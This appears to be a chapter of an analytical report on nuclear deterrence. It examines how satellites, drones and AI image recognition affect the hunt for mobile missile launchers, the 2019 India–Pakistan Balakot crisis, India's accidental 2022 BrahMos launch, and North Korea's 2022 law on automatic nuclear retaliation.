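A mobile launcher is a large truck that carries, raises and fires a missile. It has little protection against a nearby explosion, so its crew depends on concealment. In peacetime the truck usually sits in a garrison or a tunnel. In a crisis the crew drives out, parks under trees or in a shed, and moves again before the enemy can act on a sighting. The army can also build spare shelters and scatter decoys. Decoys are cheap because a launcher is "little more than a dressed-up tractor-trailer rig", according to a RAND study quoted by Clary and Narang.

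The attacker has to detect a vehicle, identify it as a launcher, keep track of it, and strike before it leaves. No single tool does all of this:

- Radar satellites make images from reflected radio pulses, so they work at night and through cloud. But a satellite in low orbit stays overhead for only a few minutes.
- Drones can circle for hours, and their radar can pick out moving vehicles. Air defences can shoot them down.
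- Signals intelligence picks up radio traffic between a launcher and its headquarters, but a crew can stay silent.
- Image-recognition software sorts the pictures and flags those that may show a launcher.

A satellite in a much higher orbit can watch one region continuously. In *3 satellites to track all?*, Chen describes a Chinese radar satellite that followed an oil tanker about 340 metres long from an altitude of 35,800 km. A missile truck would be harder to follow because it is less than a tenth as long and drives among thousands of other trucks.

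### How quickly a sighting goes stale

Suppose a satellite photographs a launcher, which then drives off at 40 km/h in an unknown direction. After a time t, a launcher with speed v could be anywhere in a circle with an area of

A = π(vt)²

If the delay doubles, the area quadruples. An attacker who has lost track of the launcher could try to bombard the whole circle. The last column of the table assumes that one nuclear warhead wrecks every truck within 2 km, a round figure chosen for illustration. The column ignores the overlap between blasts, so the true number of warheads needed would be higher.

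| Time since the sighting | Greatest distance | Area to search | Warheads to cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 6.7 km | 140 km² | 11 |
| 24 minutes | 16 km | 804 km² | 64 |
| 1 hour | 40 km | 5,027 km² | 400 |

India has about 190 warheads, too few to be sure of hitting even one launcher that had been free to drive anywhere for an hour. Launchers mostly keep to roads, which makes them much easier to target. After an hour on a road with no junctions, a launcher would be somewhere along an 80 km stretch, which 20 warheads would cover, but every junction would add more road to search.

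Aircraft can look for the launcher instead of bombarding the area. In Narang and Sagan's volume, Clary adapts a 2001 RAND study in which a launcher stays put for five minutes after it is located. If alerting a waiting aircraft takes one minute, the aircraft can fly almost 60 km in the remaining four. One aircraft can therefore cover about 11,000 square km. Covering North Korea would take 11 aircraft in the air and another 33 in transit or on the ground, which the United States could manage. Covering Pakistan would take 80 in the air and 240 in reserve, nearly half of India's ground-attack aircraft. Clary thinks this would probably exceed India's abilities, because flights to south-western Pakistan are long and India has few tankers.

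Even these figures apply only if someone has pinpointed the launcher and nobody is shooting at the aircraft. Clary expects that suppressing either country's air defences would take many days, and the launchers could operate in relative safety until then.

### What better software would change

The RAND study assumed that software would recognise 80 per cent of moving launchers, but would also mistake 20 per cent of moving trucks and 5 per cent of moving cars for launchers. Clary applied these rates to a hypothetical Chinese force of 100 launchers, ten of them moving. The software would flag eight of the ten, along with more than 1.4 million ordinary vehicles.

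Pakistan has far less traffic, with about 500,000 trucks and buses and 2.7 million cars in 2015, according to Clary. Under the same assumptions about how many are moving in the countryside, the software would flag about 25,000 ordinary vehicles along with the eight launchers. A radar that needed a third of a second to re-examine each one would take a little over two hours to finish, by which time most of the sightings would be useless.

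Image recognition has improved greatly since 2001. If both error rates fell a hundredfold, the false alarms in Pakistan would drop to about 250, and the radar could check them all in under 90 seconds. In a country the size of Pakistan, AI could therefore make an impossible search feasible for launchers on the move, though the other 90 launchers would still be parked out of sight.

Pakistan could also make its launchers harder for the software to identify. Clary suggests disguising a launcher as a crane or a box truck, or covering it with something that reduces its radar reflection. An attacker could set the software to flag anything that remotely resembles a launcher, but this would bring back the false alarms. Launchers often travel with escort vehicles, which makes them easier to recognise, and an army that knew this could send some out alone.

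AI may help most with combining the evidence. In Inside Science's *Playing Nuclear Chess with North Korea* (2017), the analyst Jeffrey Lewis asked whether the United States could merge its satellite data reliably and get the result to commanders in time. Software that matches a radar image with a drone track and an intercepted radio call could save many of the minutes in the table, but it could not show what no sensor had recorded. The country hiding the missiles can also use computers, for example to plan journeys around the predictable times when satellites pass.

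### The odds that one missile survives

An attacker who destroys most of an arsenal has still failed if the survivors can reach its cities. Suppose each launcher is destroyed with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n launchers survives is then

1 − pⁿ

| Chance of destroying each launcher | At least one of 10 survives | At least one of 50 survives |
|---|---|---|
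| 90% | 65% | 99.5% |
| 95% | 40% | 92% |
| 99% | 10% | 39.5% |

To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 50, the attacker would need a 99.8 per cent chance of destroying each one.

Real failures are not independent, however, which can help either side. If the 50 launchers were still in five garrisons of ten, and the attacker had a 90 per cent chance of destroying each garrison, it would destroy 45 launchers on average, the same as before. But the chance that any launcher survived would be only 41 per cent, because the attacker would need five successes instead of 50. A spy who supplied the dispersal plan could do similar damage. Jamming or decoys, on the other hand, can protect many launchers at once. If there were a 10 per cent chance that they had defeated the whole surveillance system, the attacker could never be more than 90 per cent sure of success, however accurate its weapons.

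Clary and Narang expect Pakistan's warheads to be somewhat clustered, especially early in a crisis. Aircraft share bases, an underground store might hold dozens of launchers, and the Ababeel missile is meant to carry several warheads. But a store might be empty, and India would still have to use warheads on it, perhaps one for each entrance.

### Is hiding still good enough?

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press started much of the current debate with a 2017 article, which they summarised in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. They used unclassified models and map analysis to test the main ways of protecting nuclear weapons, and found fortified sites had lost most of their protective value against the United States. In 1985, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo. By 2017 the figure was about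 90 per cent. Clary largely accepts this finding, which implies that missiles in tunnels or bunkers are vulnerable if the enemy knows their location.

Their case against mobile missiles is weaker. Ludvik (2017) explains in *Article Review 88* that they mapped how much of North Korea's road network various sensors could observe, and conceded in a footnote that the results would not carry over directly to much larger countries such as Russia and China. According to Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, the same analysis assumed that satellite passes every 24 minutes, supplemented by drones and other sensors, would be enough for real-time tracking. A launcher can travel 16 km in 24 minutes, so the result depends on drones surviving and covering the gaps. *Stage 1 Example*, a research proposal published by the Stanton Foundation, similarly argues that gaps of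 tens of minutes would repeatedly let launchers get away, and that pessimists have played this down.

Lieber and Press wrote that mobile forces were becoming harder to hide but that finding them "remains a major challenge."

Studies that model the radar in more detail are less alarming. In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT, MacDonald simulated satellite constellations and the attacks they could support. Tracking launchers required at least 50 radar satellites, costing a few hundred billion dollars, and cheap or existing countermeasures could defeat the system. At $300 billion, the system would cost nearly seven times India's average annual defence spending in the two decades after its nuclear tests. Satellites may become much cheaper, but the countermeasures could still defeat the system.

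Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, also doubted that a proposed American radar system could follow China's launchers continuously. But Li still considered the launchers vulnerable, because the United States had enough warheads to make up for poor information. India does not have that option against Pakistan.

Recent writing on AI has not overturned these results. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* describes dispersed launchers as easy to destroy once an attacker has their accurate, current positions, but extremely hard to track for long enough to strike. The attacker would also have to hit them all within minutes. The AI models of 2026 are far more capable than anything available to Lieber and Press, so old estimates of what software can recognise deserve little trust. Old estimates that depend on orbits, driving speeds and air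 defences are more reliable.

### Launcher hunts in war

The best-known test came in the 1991 Gulf War, when the United States and its allies flew nearly 1,500 strikes against Iraq's Scud missile launchers. Aircrews believed they had destroyed about 80. According to Clary and Narang, they probably destroyed none and instead hit decoys and vehicles such as fuel tankers. Crews saw 42 launches but attacked a target after only eight. In exercises before the war, American crews had failed to hit a mobile launcher even when given its exact coordinates.

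NATO did little better against Serbian tanks in 1999. Clary reports that NATO first counted 150 tanks destroyed and later revised this to 93, while a former NATO staff officer put the true number as low as 12. The Serbs made decoys from the linings of milk cartons, which reflect radar, and from containers of water that warmed in the sun.

Both wars took place before armed drones could circle over a road all day. Israel had such drones in June 2025, along with control of much of the sky over western Iran, and its military said it had disabled about half of Iran's missile launchers in twelve days. Even if that claim was accurate, Iran could still fire missiles on the last morning. Destroying half the launchers helps in a conventional war because fewer missiles arrive, but if the missiles were nuclear, leaving the other half able to fire would be a catastrophe for the attacker.

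### India's interest in disarming Pakistan

Clary and Narang argue that India has been developing the option of a counterforce strike on Pakistan's longer-range nuclear weapons. This option is attractive because it might solve the problem of the Nasr, Pakistan's short-range nuclear missile. If Pakistan used one on Indian tanks, Indian leaders might not be willing to destroy Pakistani cities in return, even though their doctrine implies they would. A limited reply would leave Pakistan free to strike an Indian city next. Destroying Pakistan's long-range missiles, perhaps several dozen, would avoid both problems and could also count as massive retaliation.

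Part of their evidence comes from former officials. Shivshankar Menon, a former national security adviser, said that the doctrine has "far greater flexibility than it gets credit for". Lieutenant General B.S. Nagal, a former head of the Strategic Forces Command, wrote openly in favour of pre-emption and wanted surveillance that could track an enemy's nuclear weapons in real time, day and night. These were personal opinions, but the government did not disown them when it had the chance.

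The rest of their evidence concerns India's surveillance equipment. In 2003 India's best imaging satellite could make out objects about 6 metres across, enough to find a hangar but not a truck. By 2018 the limit was 0.65 metres, and India also had two radar satellites and Israeli Heron drones with a range of 1,000 km. A drone over a suspected storage site could follow any launcher that came out. If Pakistan moved air defences there to stop the drone, the move might confirm that the site was important.

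India had good reasons to buy most of this equipment even without a plan to disarm Pakistan. Satellites also serve civilian purposes, and long-range missiles are meant to deter China. Clary and Narang think the number of accurate, quick-firing missiles is harder to explain this way. They make a persuasive case that India wants the option of disarming Pakistan, but their case is weaker on whether any government has chosen it.

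They think India would have "only a modest chance" of eliminating Pakistan's long-range force, even after heavy investment. Pakistan's nuclear-capable jets normally fly from four airfields but could spread to dozens of others, and India might need nearly 100 warheads, much of its arsenal, to be confident of destroying them. War on the Rocks reports that critics have called the debate moot because India lacks the sensors and weapons for such a strike, and that Narang himself doubted that India could do it at the time.

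Missile defence might tempt an Indian leader to try anyway. Clary and Narang imagine a strike that destroys 90 per cent of the force and leaves about five missiles. The two-layer defence considered earlier, which stops 91 per cent of missiles, would have a 62 per cent chance of intercepting all five, so the leader would be accepting a 38 per cent risk that at least one nuclear warhead got through.

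### North Korea is easier to search

North Korea is a little more than an eighth of Pakistan's size, has far fewer vehicles, and faces the United States, which has better sensors than India and many more warheads. North Korea's launchers are easier to find than Pakistan's on every measure used so far. Outsiders have also located some of their bases. Jefferson Public Radio's *Commercial Satellites Reveal North Korean Missile Base* (2018) describes commercial satellite images that revealed the layout of one base, Sakkanmol, including deep tunnels for the missiles. An attacker could try to collapse the tunnel entrances to trap any launchers still inside.

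North Korea's mountains help hide its missiles by blocking the view of satellites and drones that look from the side, which lengthens the gaps between sightings. Clary notes that North Korea has long been suspected of building decoy shelters and has produced dummy vehicles and missiles for decades. He considers false alarms more manageable there than in China, though perhaps still impossibly difficult.

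An American president considering a disarming strike would also have to weigh conventional retaliation, because North Korean artillery could still hit Seoul even if the strike destroyed every nuclear missile. Ludvik points out that stronger states have considered disarming small nuclear powers before and have always held back, most often because of the threat of such retaliation.

### How fear of tracking loosens control

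Studies that find tracking difficult reassure outsiders more than the government that might be attacked. The need to be nearly certain of finding everything discourages an attacker, but the target still has to worry about a small chance of losing everything, and it doesn't know what the other side's satellites can see. Clary and Narang write that Pakistan must react to "the mere possibility" of an Indian counterforce option. AI makes this uncertainty worse because a rival can't inspect secret software or count it from space. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) lists perceptions as one way AI may affect deterrence, separately from its use in command systems.

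A government that believes its launchers can be tracked has a strong reason to send them out early. In the earlier example, 50 launchers in five garrisons had a 41 per cent chance that at least one would survive, and dispersal raised this to 99.5 per cent. But a launcher that leaves without its warhead can't retaliate, so dispersal usually means sending out complete weapons, which can already count as delegation under Narang's broad definition.

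Hiding from signals intelligence weakens control further, because a crew that must avoid transmitting can't report its position, ask questions or confirm that it has received an order. It can still listen for broadcasts, as a submarine does, but if the broadcasts stop, it needs the kind of standing instructions that Khan described for the Nasr.

FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) warns that states may also respond to better tracking by building more weapons. If each launcher had a 95 per cent chance of being destroyed, going from 10 launchers to 50 would raise the chance of a survivor from 40 to 92 per cent without giving any officer new authority. Decoys and spare shelters would also help and would cost less. Pakistan does not seem to have rushed to build more warheads. Clary and Narang cited projections of as many as 250 by 2025, while SIPRI's estimate for January 2026 was about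 170.

There is also little evidence that tracking has already changed who can launch. If Arceneaux is right that Pakistan planned for early delegation because of India's army, better sensors may matter more as a reason to delegate sooner in a crisis than as the original cause of delegation.

Fear of tracking is a weaker reason to automate retaliation than fear of losing leaders. An automatic system of the kind discussed in *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) could send an order after the leaders were dead, but it could not replace a launcher the enemy had found and destroyed. A state worried mainly about its launchers would gain more from faster warning and early dispersal. Nagal's writings would give Pakistan reason to worry about both, because he proposed attacking its leaders and command posts as well as its missiles.

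## 2019 to 2022: the Balakot crisis and India's accidental missile launch

In February 2019, India and Pakistan exchanged air strikes and threatened each other with missiles. Three years later, an Indian unit fired a cruise missile into Pakistan by mistake. Neither side is known to have come close to launching a nuclear weapon, but in both episodes officers and ministers acted on bad information.

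### The air strike and the air battle

On 14 February 2019, a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama, in Kashmir. Jaish-e-Mohammed, a militant group based in Pakistan, claimed the attack. On 26 February, Indian aircraft bombed what India called the group's training camp near Balakot. The site lay outside Kashmir, in a part of Pakistan that India had not attacked since the 1971 war.

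India apparently expected Pakistan not to retaliate for the strike. Yusuf (2019), in *The Pulwama Crisis*, traces this belief to 2016, when Indian troops raided Pakistani-held Kashmir after a similar attack and Pakistan simply denied that the raid had happened. Moeed Yusuf later became Pakistan's national security adviser, but Lisa Curtis, who handled South Asia at the White House during the crisis, partly supports his account. She told the Stimson Center (2022) that people took early US statements as a green light for an Indian strike. According to Yusuf, Pakistan also misread the statements, seeing more American support for India than there was, and so distrusted US assurances that India would stop after one strike.

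India said it had killed "a very large number" of militants, while Pakistan said the bombs had hit an empty hillside. Yusuf writes that all independent accounts found limited damage, which may have been what India intended. Whether the strike killed anyone is still disputed.

On the same day, Pakistan's military announced that the National Command Authority (NCA) would meet. Its spokesman, Major General Asif Ghafoor, said, "I hope you know what the NCA means and what it constitutes", as The Week recalled. Yusuf counts this meeting as the only nuclear signal from either side. The Authority would have to meet before any deliberate nuclear launch, so an outsider could not have told from the announcement whether Pakistan was bluffing or preparing for one.

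On 27 February, Pakistani aircraft struck targets in Indian Kashmir. In the air battle that followed, Pakistan shot down an Indian MiG-21 and captured its pilot, Wing Commander Abhinandan Varthaman. Pakistan claimed to have shot down a second Indian aircraft, and India claimed that Varthaman had shot down a Pakistani F-16. India displayed pieces of an American-made air-to-air missile, described by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The pieces are evidence that an F-16 took part, but not that Pakistan lost one. India also offered radar images of an aircraft disappearing as evidence of the loss. DFRLab's *Indian Plane Shot Down Over Pakistan in February* (2019) called this evidence unverified and circumstantial. An aircraft can also disappear from radar by flying low behind a mountain.

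### The helicopter

During the same battle, an Indian air defence crew at Srinagar fired an Israeli-made Spyder missile at an Indian Mi-17 helicopter, killing six airmen and a civilian. According to ThePrint's *IAF probe confirms 27 February Budgam chopper crash*, the crew thought the helicopter was an unmanned aircraft, although air traffic controllers were in contact with its pilots and knew it was returning.

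The helicopter's transponder, which identifies an aircraft as friendly when a radar queries it, was off. Air force headquarters had ordered crews to leave transponders on, but crews at Srinagar routinely switched them off because the signals interfered with civilian transmissions and could help an enemy identify the aircraft. The Week (2020) also reports that a controller had failed to direct the helicopter to a safe zone.

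The air force's aircraft-tracking computer network had not marked the helicopter as hostile. If the missile had been set to fire only at aircraft marked as hostile, the seven people would probably have lived. But a stricter setting might have classified any slow, low aircraft without a transponder signal as a drone, and with a machine, the controllers would have had even less time to object.

Highly automated air defences have made similar mistakes. In *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (2026), Dhruv Shukla, an Indian air force officer, describes how a US Patriot battery in Kuwait mistook a returning British Tornado jet for a radar-homing missile in 2003. The battery's crew fired in self-defence and killed both airmen. Shukla argues that nobody expected such missiles in the area and that a deliberate pause could have allowed the crew to identify the jet correctly. In December 2024, the cruiser USS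 Gettysburg shot down an American fighter about a minute after detecting it, as the jet was preparing to land on its carrier. The ship's identification equipment had failed an average of 11 times a day in the previous week.

It is unclear when India's ministers learned that friendly fire had destroyed the helicopter. If they had blamed Pakistan, they would have had seven more deaths to avenge on the evening when India was reportedly threatening missile strikes. The Wire, an Indian news site, cites a report that the air force was asked to withhold the finding during the 2019 election. In 2023, a court martial found the base's chief operations officer guilty of ordering the shot and recommended his dismissal. The Hindu reported that this still needed confirmation while a court considered the case.

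### The night of 27 February

That evening, India's national security adviser, Ajit Doval, telephoned Asim Munir, then the head of Pakistan's main intelligence agency. Doval said India was prepared to escalate, according to a Reuters reconstruction in Dawn's *How Pakistan, India pulled back from brink of war* (2019). A Pakistani minister and a Western diplomat said India had threatened to fire six missiles at targets in Pakistan. The minister said Pakistan had promised to fire three for every Indian missile.

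An Indian official told Reuters that India knew of no such threat. But Prime Minister Modi later said repeatedly that he had been ready for a "night of murder" if Pakistan had not returned the pilot. Lewis notes that accounts vary from six to twelve missiles, and that the threat may have been a bluff. Reuters found no suggestion that the missiles would carry nuclear warheads, although Pakistani radar crews could not have confirmed this while the missiles were in flight.

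In his memoir, quoted by The Wire (2023), former US secretary of state Mike Pompeo writes that a call from his Indian counterpart woke him one night in Hanoi, where he was attending President Trump's meeting with Kim Jong Un. The caller believed that Pakistan had begun to prepare its nuclear weapons for a strike, and said India was considering its own escalation. Pompeo asked him to wait. Pakistan's army chief, General Qamar Bajwa, then told Pompeo this was untrue, but Bajwa believed that India was preparing its nuclear weapons. Pompeo writes that US officials needed "a few hours" to convince each side that the other was not preparing for nuclear war.

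If Pompeo is right, both governments believed something false and dangerous at the same time. But he calls the Indian official "him", and India's foreign minister, Sushma Swaraj, was a woman, so it is uncertain who called. John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, spoke to Doval that night. ThePrint's *India-Pakistan Balakot tensions were never really a crisis 'in substance'* quotes Bolton's memoir as saying there "never really had been" a crisis "in substance". Yusuf also thought the nuclear risk had been extremely low. The Reuters account confirms the American calls and the conventional threats but doesn't mention nuclear preparations, so the claim about those preparations rests largely on Pompeo's word.

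On 28 February, Pakistan's prime minister, Imran Khan, announced that the pilot would go home. He told parliament that a threat of a missile attack the night before had been "defused". The Pakistani minister told Reuters that China and the United Arab Emirates had also helped to calm the crisis. Curtis disagrees about China, saying it gave Pakistan information that contributed to the escalation.

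### The missile of 9 March 2022

The missile India fired by accident was very probably a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that US intelligence lists as non-nuclear. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022) reconstructs its flight from Pakistani statements.

| Pakistan time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:43:43 | Pakistani air defence detects an object near Sirsa, 104 km inside India, flying south-west |
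| After 70 to 80 km | The object turns north-west, towards Pakistan |
| 18:46:45 | It crosses the border |
| 18:50:29 | It crashes near the town of Mian Channu |

Based on these times, the missile was over Pakistan for 3 minutes 44 seconds, two seconds less than Pakistani officers said. It damaged property but hurt nobody.

Pakistan's radar probably missed the start of the missile's flight. Indian officials said the missile took off near Ambala, about 175 km from where Pakistan first detected it, and the Federation of American Scientists finds this more likely because India has a BrahMos base there. At the speed Pakistan reported, Mach 2.5 to 3, the missile would have flown for three to four minutes before Pakistan detected it. That speed is also doubtful, because Pakistan's account of the missile's 124 km flight over its territory implies an average of about 550 metres a second, or less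 than Mach 2. The missile may have slowed down near the end, or some of the figures may be wrong.

Pakistan had 406 seconds between detecting the missile and its impact. The allowances given earlier for confirming a warning, reaching the leader and sending an order add up to 360 seconds, so the prime minister would have had 46 seconds to decide. For part of the 406 seconds, the missile seemed to be heading for a firing range in India.

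Pakistan did not try to shoot the missile down, and its officers explained that they follow different rules in peacetime. Bloomberg's *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022) cites unnamed people who said Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile back but stopped because an initial assessment suggested something was wrong. Pakistan also grounded military and civilian aircraft for nearly six hours and reportedly kept front-line bases on alert until 14 March.

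According to Bloomberg's sources, Indian officers shut down their other missile systems to prevent a second launch but did not use the hotline between the two armies' senior commanders. The Wire mentions a claim that India alerted Pakistan's military, but could not confirm it. In India's first public explanation, two days after the accident, the defence ministry blamed a "technical malfunction" and said "it is learnt that the missile landed in an area of Pakistan", as quoted in DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). USIP, a US government-funded peace institute, suggests that India may not have tracked its own missile. Pakistan rejected India's "simplistic explanation" in a statement from its Press Information Department, *Indian Official Acceptance of Accidental Firing of Missile* (2022).

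### What India's inquiry found

In August 2022, India dismissed three air force officers, including a commanding officer of the BrahMos unit. The air force, quoted by Janes (2022), blamed their "deviation from the Standard Operating Procedures". In March 2024, it told a Delhi court that the inquiry had heard 16 witnesses and found that the missile's combat connectors had been left plugged into a junction box, according to Editorji's *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan* (2024). The air force said that the missiles were due to travel by road for an inspection and that the convoy commander had failed to make sure the connectors were unplugged first.

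Some analysts doubt that this was an accident, though the evidence does not prove that the crew meant to fire. Indian defence sources had said that launching a BrahMos meant bypassing mechanical and software locks and entering launch codes, which is hard to do through carelessness alone. Two Pakistani analysts writing for CISS think it much more likely that the crew fired without authority. Kazmi, also at CISS, argues that the court filing points to either a careless or a deliberate launch. The Federation of American Scientists notes that India had a reason to blame people instead of equipment, because it had just sold the BrahMos to the Philippines for about $375 million.

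According to the inquiry, the crew skipped a simple physical precaution during a peacetime inspection. Even this account is worrying for India's canisterised nuclear missiles, which depend more on crew discipline if their warheads are already fitted.

### What an automatic response would have done

If Pakistan had given a computer authority to retaliate, the computer's response would have depended on the rule its designers chose. The table applies three possible rules to the 2022 accident and to the six conventional missiles that India reportedly threatened to fire in 2019.

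| The computer retaliates if | Accident in 2022 | Six missiles in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Any missile crosses the border | Yes, at 18:46:45 | Yes |
| Several missiles cross together | No | Yes |
| A nuclear explosion occurs | No | No |

The first rule would have started a missile exchange over a mistake. The second would have turned a conventional strike into a nuclear war if the retaliation were nuclear. The third is the safest, but a state that fears decapitation may find it too slow, because the explosion that triggers it could also destroy the computer or its communications. Counting missiles is also unreliable, because one missile aimed at the leader's bunker could look much like the stray BrahMos.

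Pakistani officers apparently used information that would be hard to write into a rule. They knew the two countries were at peace and a ceasefire in Kashmir was holding, and a single missile made little sense as an attack. Modern AI could also weigh such facts, and might do so faster. But Patil and Rawat (2025), in *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Systems and Escalation Risks*, argue that people are better at considering the wider context and finding ways to de-escalate. They want AI in nuclear matters to offer "suggestion, not action". One of their reasons is that AI tends to favour escalation, for which they cite a 2024 study of language models. AI has improved so much since then that the study is weak evidence about current systems.

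Automatic interception would have carried a different risk, because several airliners were close to the missile's path and a defence system that fired without checking might have hit one of them.

In 2019, correcting the false beliefs took hours. If each country had used software that raised its nuclear alert whenever it detected preparations by the other, two false reports could have set off the same kind of spiral as in the Korean border-clash example. Instead, people had time during the hours Pompeo describes to deny the reports before anyone acted on them.

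Human delay was not always helpful. India's two days of silence after the accidental launch in 2022 left Pakistan to work out for itself whether it was under attack. A launcher could sensibly be designed to warn the other country automatically whenever a missile left without an order. Pakistan might not believe the warning, because India could send the same message before a real attack, but it would give Pakistani officers a reason to wait.

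### Restraint or luck?

Indian and Pakistani officials tend to see these events as proof that their systems work. In March 2022, India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, told parliament that India's missile safety procedures were of the highest order, according to Rediff's *India's missile system highly safe, secure* (2022). Pakistani sources quoted by The News credited their country's restraint and the pilot's release with preventing a war in 2019. This view has some support, since neither government carried out its missile threats in 2019 and Pakistan did not retaliate in 2022. Yusuf adds that nuclear threats had become rarer with each crisis since 1998 because both sides had grown more confident in deterrence. The fighting of May 2025, which came after he wrote, tested that confidence again.

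But Yusuf also writes that outside powers, mainly the United States, were essential in ending the earlier crises, and that both countries shape their threats partly to draw those powers in. A government that expects Washington to step in may take risks it would otherwise avoid. Joshua White, a former White House official, told Reuters that the confusion over basic facts in 2019 should make both countries doubt that they can easily control a crisis.

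Luck mattered as well. The captured pilot survived, so Pakistan could return him, and the stray missile killed nobody. The Federation of American Scientists and USIP both warn that the same accident could have been far more dangerous during the 2019 crisis. By the air force's account, it happened while a unit was preparing to move missiles by road, which crews would do far more often in a crisis. A calculation that treats the launch date as random therefore understates the risk. It gives only about a 0.3 per cent chance of the launch falling in the worst three days of the crisis, out of the 1,107 days between the Balakot strike and the accident.

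American mediation also took hours in 2019. In 2022, the missile was over Pakistan for less than four minutes, and no mediator could have intervened before it landed.

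## 2022 to 2025: North Korea's automatic retaliation clause and how it could work

On 8 September 2022, North Korea's parliament, the Supreme People's Assembly, passed a law providing for automatic nuclear retaliation. Under the law's third article, if an enemy attack endangers the nuclear command system, a nuclear strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately" according to a plan decided in advance. The law leaves open whether a person or a machine would launch the strike, and specialists have interpreted it both ways.

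### The laws of 2013 and 2022

The 2013 law dealt with nuclear command briefly, giving the final decision to Kim Jong Un as supreme commander. Nautilus Institute's *DPRK's NC3 System* found little else that North Korea had officially declared on the subject. The 2022 law replaced the 2013 law and covered nuclear command in much more detail.

| | 2013 law | 2022 law |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Kim, as supreme commander | Kim, as president of state affairs, with "all decisive powers" |
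| Who assists him | Not mentioned | A command organisation whose members he appoints |
| If an attack endangers the command system | Not mentioned | Automatic and immediate nuclear strike |
| When North Korea may use nuclear weapons | To repel an attack by a hostile nuclear state, and to retaliate | Also first, under broad conditions |

According to Davenport (2022), in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, and SBS News' *'Threat to peace, security'*, North Korea may now fire first if

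- it detects an imminent attack with weapons of mass destruction,
- it detects an imminent attack of any kind on its leaders or its nuclear command organisation,
- it judges a "fatal military attack against important strategic objects" to be on the horizon, or
- it needs nuclear weapons for "taking the initiative in war".

The condition about leaders covers nearly the same danger as the automatic clause, but takes effect earlier. It lets Kim fire if he expects South Korea to carry out its plans to kill him. If he waits and the attack begins, the automatic clause applies.

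Analysts differ on how much the law changed North Korea's nuclear policy. IFANS's *DPRK's Law on the Nuclear Forces Policy* argues that North Korea used to treat nuclear weapons as a last resort and has now opened the way to using them first in a conventional war. Davenport thinks the central strategy has stayed the same since 2013. In 19FortyFive's *North Korea Showcases to the World Its Dangerous Nuclear Weapons Strategy*, Ankit Panda singles out the automatic clause as the most important new declaration. The clause has been in the law since 2022, although ARY News' *North Korea amends law to launch Nukes if Leader attacked* presented it as an amendment in 2026.

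North Korea's parliament is largely symbolic, and Davenport doubts that the law would stop Kim from changing his policy. The law is therefore better evidence of what he wants his enemies to believe than of what his officers would do.

Kim holds both titles in the table, so the change gave nobody else any power. In APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, Lee Sangkyu of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses interprets the change as a move from military to national decision-making, in which political consequences count as well as military ones. 38 North suspects the change reflects Kim's relations with the army, and takes it as a sign that he doesn't want officers to have a larger role.

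Lee expects the command organisation to include senior party and state officials as well as military commanders. He thinks its secretariat might plan nuclear operations and send unlocking codes directly to the launch units, much as Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division does.

### Five ways to retaliate for a dead leader

38 North's 2022 study describes five ways Kim could pass on a launch order or the authority to give one. If a bunker-busting missile killed him while a missile brigade had its launchers hidden in mountain tunnels, the brigade's next step would depend on which of the five he had chosen.

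Under an automatic order, Kim records his instructions in advance and releases them to his commanders when he comes to fear an attack. The brigade fires whatever weapons it has at targets assigned in peacetime. Kim shares no authority, but to prevent misuse he would probably keep warheads and missiles in separate places, under separate chains of command, until a crisis began. A surprise attack might therefore come before the brigade had received either the order or its warheads.

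Under devolution, the brigade waits for an order from a successor. Unlike a recorded order, a successor could also negotiate an end to the war. But he may be dead too. He might also be a rival to Kim in peacetime or refuse to retaliate.

38 North's "delegation" requires Kim to order the launch while he is alive and to leave the details to his generals. The brigade would already have the order when he died, and its commander would work out how best to carry it out. Kim could die before giving the order, or give it so early that he loses control of a crisis he might have survived. He also has to trust his generals to carry it out, even though he has dismissed generals at an exceptionally high rate.

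Under pre-delegation, a brigade commander who has lost contact with Kim decides for himself whether to launch, however little he knows about events in the capital. The missiles are ready at the start of a war, but the arrangement implies that others are as fit as Kim to make the decision, which undermines his claim to absolute authority.

A hybrid system would give conditional authority only to some elite units with short-range weapons, and keep the missiles that can reach Japan, Guam and the United States under Kim's personal control. This would limit the number of officers he has to trust. But the units with the most freedom to launch would be those nearest the front, where confusion is greatest. A single short-range nuclear missile fired at South Korea could still provoke an American response that would end his regime.

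### What "automatically" could mean

38 North interprets the law as providing for an automatic order that people would carry out. Its main evidence is that the command organisation assists Kim in "the whole course" from decision to execution, which implies that people remain involved. The law also has no provision for passing authority to a successor. 38 North infers that the surviving leaders are meant only to send the order quickly, not to review the plan. It acknowledges that it is unclear how a plan fixed in advance fits with advice at every stage.

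APLN's Lee agrees that the law does not delegate authority to officers, but he thinks the clause suggests an automated system. He compares it to the Soviet Perimeter system and expects North Korea to try to build something similar in the long term, if it has the technology.

How the clause works depends on who decides that the command system is "in danger". If Kim decides, the clause fails when he dies before sending the order. If the command organisation decides, its members hold some of his authority. If each brigade commander opens a sealed plan when the radio goes silent, the result is close to pre-delegation. The plan fixes his targets, but he still has to judge whether it is time to launch. The launch decision is fully automated only if sensors trigger the order without human judgment.

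The law's wording best fits a prepared order, with Kim or the command organisation deciding when to send it. Pre-delegation is hard to find in a text that gives Kim all the decisive powers. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* reports that the 2026 constitution contains a written power to delegate to the command organisation, so the 2022 law may not have settled the question of delegation.

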